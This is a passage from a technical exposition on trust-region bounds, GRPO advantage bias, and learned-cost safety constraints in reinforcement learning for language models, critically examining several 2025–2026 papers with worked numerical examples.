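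The policy that generates the responses also differs from the one being trained, even before the first update. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that training usually uses one software system to generate text and another to update the model, and these systems round numbers differently. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, a rounding difference can change which subnetworks are used and shift a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001. Here, "old policy" means the one that generated the responses.

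### Replacing the discount factor

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the factor 1/(1−γ) in the earlier bounds is undefined. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives bounds that use the maximum response length T instead.

Let ρ_t be the ratio of new to old probabilities for the token at position t. By importance sampling, the exact change in expected reward is the old policy's average of R · (ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_T − 1), where R is the reward of the whole response. The surrogate L′ replaces the product with a sum, the average of R · Σ(ρ_t − 1). With two tokens,

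ρ₁ρ₂ − 1 = (ρ₁ − 1) + (ρ₂ − 1) + (ρ₁ − 1)(ρ₂ − 1),

and the surrogate drops the last term. This is the effect of changing both decisions at once, which the surrogate also missed in the example with two crossings. Qi and colleagues bound the dropped terms and obtain

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ L′ − 2ξT(T−1)α²,

where ξ is the largest absolute reward and α is the largest total variation between the policies in any state. For 4,096 tokens and a maximum reward of 1, the penalty falls below 1 only if α is below about 0.00017.

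The second bound from Qi and colleagues replaces the penalty with 4ξ times the expected sum of the total variations along a response. This penalty grows only linearly with length, and they recommend the bound for long responses. Moving a probability h from one token to another changes the expected reward by at most 2ξh, so the surrogate gain is at most 2ξ times the same sum, which is half the penalty. The bound can therefore never certify an improvement, though it does limit how much an update can lower the reward.

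### Tighter bounds for long responses

Li and colleagues call the bound that grows with T² the classical bound. In their main example, responses have 4,096 tokens and the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token, a hundredth of TRPO's usual limit. With rewards between 0 and 1, the classical bound still allows the surrogate to be wrong by as much as 1,677.

Part of this looseness comes from adding up per-token total variations. Their sum can reach 29 over a full response, although the total variation between two policies' responses cannot exceed 1. The per-token KL divergences add up to only 0.41, so the total variation is at most 0.45 by Pinsker's inequality. This estimate grows with the square root of the response length T, so the resulting "Pinsker-Marginal" bound grows as T^1.5.

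A "Mixed" bound uses the KL divergence between the policies' whole responses. The example sets this divergence at 0.01, far below 0.41, and so assumes that most tokens barely change. The table's last column also assumes a total variation of at most 0.005 per token and 0.05 for whole responses.

| Bound | Growth with length | From KL limits alone | With total variation limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 | 839 |
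| Pinsker-Marginal | T^1.5 | 35 | 25 |
| Mixed | T | 8.2 | 4.1 |

Li and colleagues call their guarantees the first non-vacuous ones for long responses, but every value in the table exceeds the largest possible reward. They also report a 409-fold improvement, but they get this figure by comparing the 1,677 in one column with the 4.1 in the other. Within either column, the improvement is about 205-fold.

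Under the example's assumptions, a total variation of 0.05 between whole responses means that the expected reward can change by at most 0.05. The Mixed bound, however, would certify an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain above 4.1, over 80 times the largest possible gain.

Another bound weights the average change at each position by the amount of text that can follow it. With the same KL limit, a change more than 1,250 tokens before the end always adds at least as much to the penalty as to the predicted gain. The bound can therefore certify an update only if enough of the gain comes from the last 1,250 tokens. A smaller KL limit would help; the Pinsker-Marginal bound, for example, falls below 1 when the limit is about 0.000003.

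### Discarding whole responses

Li and colleagues base a method called Trust Region Masking on these bounds. It compares the old and current policies at every token of a recorded response and excludes the whole response from the update if the KL divergence exceeds a threshold at any token. Li and colleagues argue that ignoring only the tokens above the threshold would not restore the guarantee, because the two policies would still differ just as much.

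The same objection applies to ignoring whole responses, as they acknowledge. The theorem requires the divergence to be below the threshold in every context the model can reach. The rule discards a response only when this condition is false, in which case the bound does not apply. Masking can therefore reveal that the guarantee has failed, and it removes some of the most damaging data, but it cannot make the guarantee hold.

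An alternative bound drops this condition and subtracts the share of discarded responses instead. But it requires a limit on the change in each token's log-probability, and its error term grows exponentially with the product of that limit and the remaining length. With a limit of 0.01 and 4,096 tokens remaining, the exponential is about 6 × 10¹⁷.

Masking also favors short responses. If each token has a 0.01% chance of exceeding the threshold, the program keeps 90% of responses with 1,000 tokens but only 20% of those with 16,000. Li and colleagues propose variants that average the divergence over the response to reduce this effect.

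In the experiments, an 8-billion-parameter model learned stably on math problems with a KL threshold of 0.05 at every token, or with a threshold of 0.001 on the average KL across tokens. The per-token threshold is 500 times the limit in the numerical example, and for 4,096 tokens the Pinsker-Marginal bound would then allow an error of about 2,600. The stable training is useful evidence for the rule, but the theorem cannot explain it.

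### Limits that depend on position

Each token affects every token written after it, so early tokens influence more of the text than late ones. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, account for this in the trust region. Their error bound weights a change at position t in proportion to T − t, the number of tokens that can follow it.

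Their method, cumulative prefix-divergence policy optimization (CPPO), has two limits. The permitted total variation for a single token starts at δ and rises to δ/w by the end of the response, where w is less than 1. A second limit, δ_b, applies to the weighted average change over all the tokens so far, so a large change early on leaves less room for later ones. If every response meets both limits, the penalty is at most

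2ξT(T−1) · δ · δ_b / w.

For one model, Mao and colleagues set δ = 0.15, δ_b = 0.015 and w = 0.8, with responses of up to 8,000 tokens. These settings give a penalty of about 360,000, while the maximum reward is 1. A uniform limit of 0.15 would give a penalty of 2.9 million, so CPPO's penalty is about eight times smaller, but the bound is still vacuous. CPPO enforces its limits only by skipping gradient terms that would move the policy further away. As with PPO's clipping, updates for other tokens can still push the policy past the limits.

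The experiments are better support for the underlying idea than the bound is. On recent competition math problems, CPPO scored between 1.9 and 5.6 percentage points higher than the method of Qi and colleagues, which was otherwise matched but used the same limit at every position. Performance fell when Mao and colleagues randomly assigned CPPO's limits to positions, so the order matters. Trust Region Masking with a limit on the maximum divergence scored below plain GRPO on two of the four models.

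Experiments by Qi and colleagues also suggest that instability comes from changes far larger than the theory's limits. They trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already sometimes solve. Training collapsed without a trust region, but not when they blocked only the updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rated answer by more than 0.5 from its value under the old policy. At most 0.5% of updates were this large. For an 8,000-token answer, the T² penalty falls below 1 only if no probability changes by more than about 0.00009.

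### The role of advantages in these bounds

Unlike TRPO's theorem, these bounds do not require exact advantages. Their surrogates use the observed reward of each complete response, so no critic can bias them. The bounds omit the sampling noise from a finite batch and assume that the reward measures what the designers care about.

In practice, the update uses an advantage estimate instead of the reward. Subtracting a fixed baseline for each prompt doesn't change the expected gradient, so the theory still applies. Other changes to the reward can alter the objective, and the theorems then apply to a different surrogate from the one the program optimizes.

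### Bias in group-relative advantages

In the simplest form of GRPO, an answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of all the answers to the same prompt. Every token in the answer receives this advantage.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, prove that this estimate is biased in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Only these mixed groups affect training, because the advantages are all zero when every answer receives the same reward. For a success rate p and G answers, the average success rate in mixed groups is

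(p − p^G) / (1 − (1−p)^G − p^G).

With p = 10% and G = 8, this is 17.6%. The 43% of groups with no correct answer no longer lower the average, so the baseline is too high for hard prompts. By the same reasoning, it is too low for easy ones.

| Answer | True advantage | Average estimate, all groups | Average estimate, mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Wrong | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.17 |

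A correct answer raises the average of its own group, so the typical correct answer is in a group with a success rate of 21%. Its estimated advantage is therefore 0.79, not the 0.82 obtained by subtracting 17.6% from 1. The true advantage is 0.90. Almost the whole gap arises because the answer makes up an eighth of its own baseline, which reduces the estimate to 7/8 of the true advantage.

Averaged over all groups, the advantage estimates for correct and wrong answers are both 7/8 of their true values. Yang and colleagues note that the average error over all groups is zero. The factor of 7/8 shortens the gradient without changing its direction, so a slightly larger learning rate compensates for it.

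Yang and colleagues' theorem does not imply their conclusion that models learn too little from hard prompts. Because unmixed groups contribute nothing to the gradient, the average over mixed groups is the average over all groups divided by the share that are mixed. The expected gradient in a mixed group is therefore about 1.5 times the true gradient at a 10% success rate and about 11 times at 1%. A program that replaces unmixed groups with new ones would thus give hard prompts more weight.

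When answers are either right or wrong, bias of this kind cannot reverse the expected gradient for a prompt. Raising the total probability of correct answers lowers that of wrong answers by the same amount, so only the difference between their average advantages matters. As long as correct answers have the higher average, the first gradient step on fresh data points in the right direction. The original GRPO formula also divides by response length, and this argument no longer holds if long and short answers have different weights.

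To correct the bias, Yang and colleagues give more weight to correct answers on hard prompts and to wrong answers on easy ones. The new weights raised GRPO's average score on five math benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 for a 4-billion-parameter model, with similar gains for two other models. These gains could come from a better balance between prompts, so they do not establish that bias had limited the models' performance.

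*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) explains why the group average works well as a baseline. It shows that the GRPO gradient is a U-statistic, an average over pairs of observations. Each term multiplies the difference between two answers' rewards by the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities. In a U-statistic from n observations, the main noise shrinks as 1/√n, while the extra noise from the pairing shrinks as 1/n. Zhou and colleagues conclude that GRPO approaches the performance of an algorithm that knows the policy's true value function. This result is about large samples, so it does not rule out a noticeable loss with only a few answers per prompt.

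### Dividing by the standard deviation

The usual form of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This adds a separate distortion that including more answers in each group does not remove.

When rewards are either right or wrong, dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards changes how much each prompt counts. In groups of eight, a prompt with a 10% success rate gets about 25% more weight than one with a 50% success rate, and the difference approaches 67% as groups get larger. Yang and colleagues prove that the bias from groups with both right and wrong answers also remains after this division.

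When outcomes are random, the division can change which answer appears best. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. On average, this reward is highest when the model predicts the true probability.

Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the model's predictions are all close to 0.7. If the outcome is yes, a small increase in the prediction raises the reward at a rate of 1/0.7. If the outcome is no, it lowers the reward at a rate of 1/0.3. These effects cancel on average, because 0.7/0.7 − 0.3/0.3 = 0. But all the answers in a group face the same outcome, so the group's rewards are more spread out when the outcome is no. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this difference in scale, so a yes pushes the prediction up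 as strongly as a no pushes it down. Because yes is more common, the prediction keeps rising until it reaches the highest value the model can give.

Bereket and Leskovec's experiments followed this pattern. With simulated data, GRPO models predicted the maximum probability whenever the true probability was above 50% and the minimum whenever it was below. Bereket and Leskovec also trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.29 with GRPO and 0.04 without the division. Accuracy was about the same in both cases, because it depends only on which side of 50% the prediction falls.

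A model trained this way to estimate the risk of a rare harm would probably report the lowest risk available. Without the division, the expected advantage is (G−1)/G times the true advantage, and this problem disappears.

### Critics for long responses

PPO needs no group because it trains a critic, but its advantages depend heavily on that critic when responses are long. With no discounting (γ = 1) and λ = 0.95, GAE weights the final reward by 0.95ⁿ for a token n steps before the end, which is 0.6% for n = 100 and practically zero for n = 1,000. The rest of the advantage comes from the critic's predictions, so almost every token in a long response receives an advantage that barely reflects whether the answer was correct.

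A program can avoid this bias by using λ = 1 for the policy, while still training the critic on less noisy targets with a lower λ. Value pretraining, which trains the critic on the starting policy's responses before the first policy update, would address the separate problem of an untrained critic determining most of the advantages in the first rounds when λ = 0.95. But even a good initial fit becomes outdated as the policy changes. *BRACE* found that the resulting gap was largest near the start of an answer, where advantages computed with λ below 1 depend most on the critic.

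Bereket and Leskovec also tested PPO with λ = 1. Its predictions were about as well calibrated as those of GRPO without the division, with a gap of 0.04 in the gene-editing task. This fits the theory that a critic used only as a baseline does not bias the gradient. They did not test lower values of λ, so the result does not show how much harm a biased critic does in long reasoning.

### Safety constraints with a learned cost model

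Developers may want to maximize a reward while keeping the rate of harmful responses below a limit. No program can check for harm the way it can check a math answer, so a cost model, a network trained on human judgments, would score each finished response. Its scores can still be wrong, even though it does not have to predict what comes next, as a cost critic does.

The bounds for language models hold for any score with a known range, so they still apply when the cost model's score replaces the reward. They then limit the expected score, not the actual harm. If the cost model underestimates harm, the underestimate acts like a level error, which smaller steps do not reduce. The primal-dual theorem for human feedback has the same limitation, since it does not cover harms that all the evaluators overlook.

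A cost model's mistakes can also reverse the sign of an advantage. Suppose one of eight answers is obviously harmful, another is harmful in a way the cost model misses, and the other six are harmless. The model assigns a cost of 1 to the first answer and 0 to the rest, for an average of 0.125. The second answer has an estimated cost advantage of −0.125, the same as the harmless ones, so training makes it more likely. With correct costs, the average would be 0.25 and the second answer's cost advantage would be +0.75. Generating more answers would not fix this, and if answers with missed harms also earn high rewards, training will favor them further.

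Group-relative costs have another weakness when harm is rare. If one response in 1,000 is harmful, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a harmful response. In the other groups, the cost has no effect on the update.

The standard deviation causes more trouble in a Lagrangian method that combines reward and cost before normalizing. Suppose that of eight answers, four are safe and correct, three are safe but wrong, and one is harmful and wrong. Correct answers earn a reward of 1, and the method subtracts the cost weight from the harmful answer's score. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the following advantages.

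| Cost weight | Correct and safe | Wrong and safe | Wrong and harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | −0.54 | −1.98 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.21 | −2.62 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.36 | −2.65 |

No advantage in a group of eight can be below −2.65, so raising the weight from 10 to 100 hardly increases the pressure against the harmful answer and mainly removes the difference between correct and wrong answers. A Lagrangian method can then no longer reduce violations by raising the weight. Removing the division by the group's standard deviation, or normalizing rewards and costs separately before applying the weight, would avoid this limit.

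An algorithm like CPO also needs cost advantages of the right size. Plain group-relative advantages from eight answers understate the change in cost by an eighth, and multiplying by 8/7 corrects this. If the advantages are also divided by the standard deviation, no single correction works because the error depends on the prompt's rate of harm. The predicted change is about 2.6 times too large for a prompt with a 1% rate and 1.9 times too large for one with a 50% rate.

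Language models are easier to test than robots because developers can generate responses from a new policy and inspect them before anyone uses it. This avoids importance weights, which are impractical for responses thousands of tokens long. If reliable human reviewers find no harm in 1,000 randomly chosen responses, the rate of harm on similar prompts is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. This test does not depend on the cost model or on the advantages used in training, but developers have to repeat it after further updates and need many more reviews to establish much lower rates.
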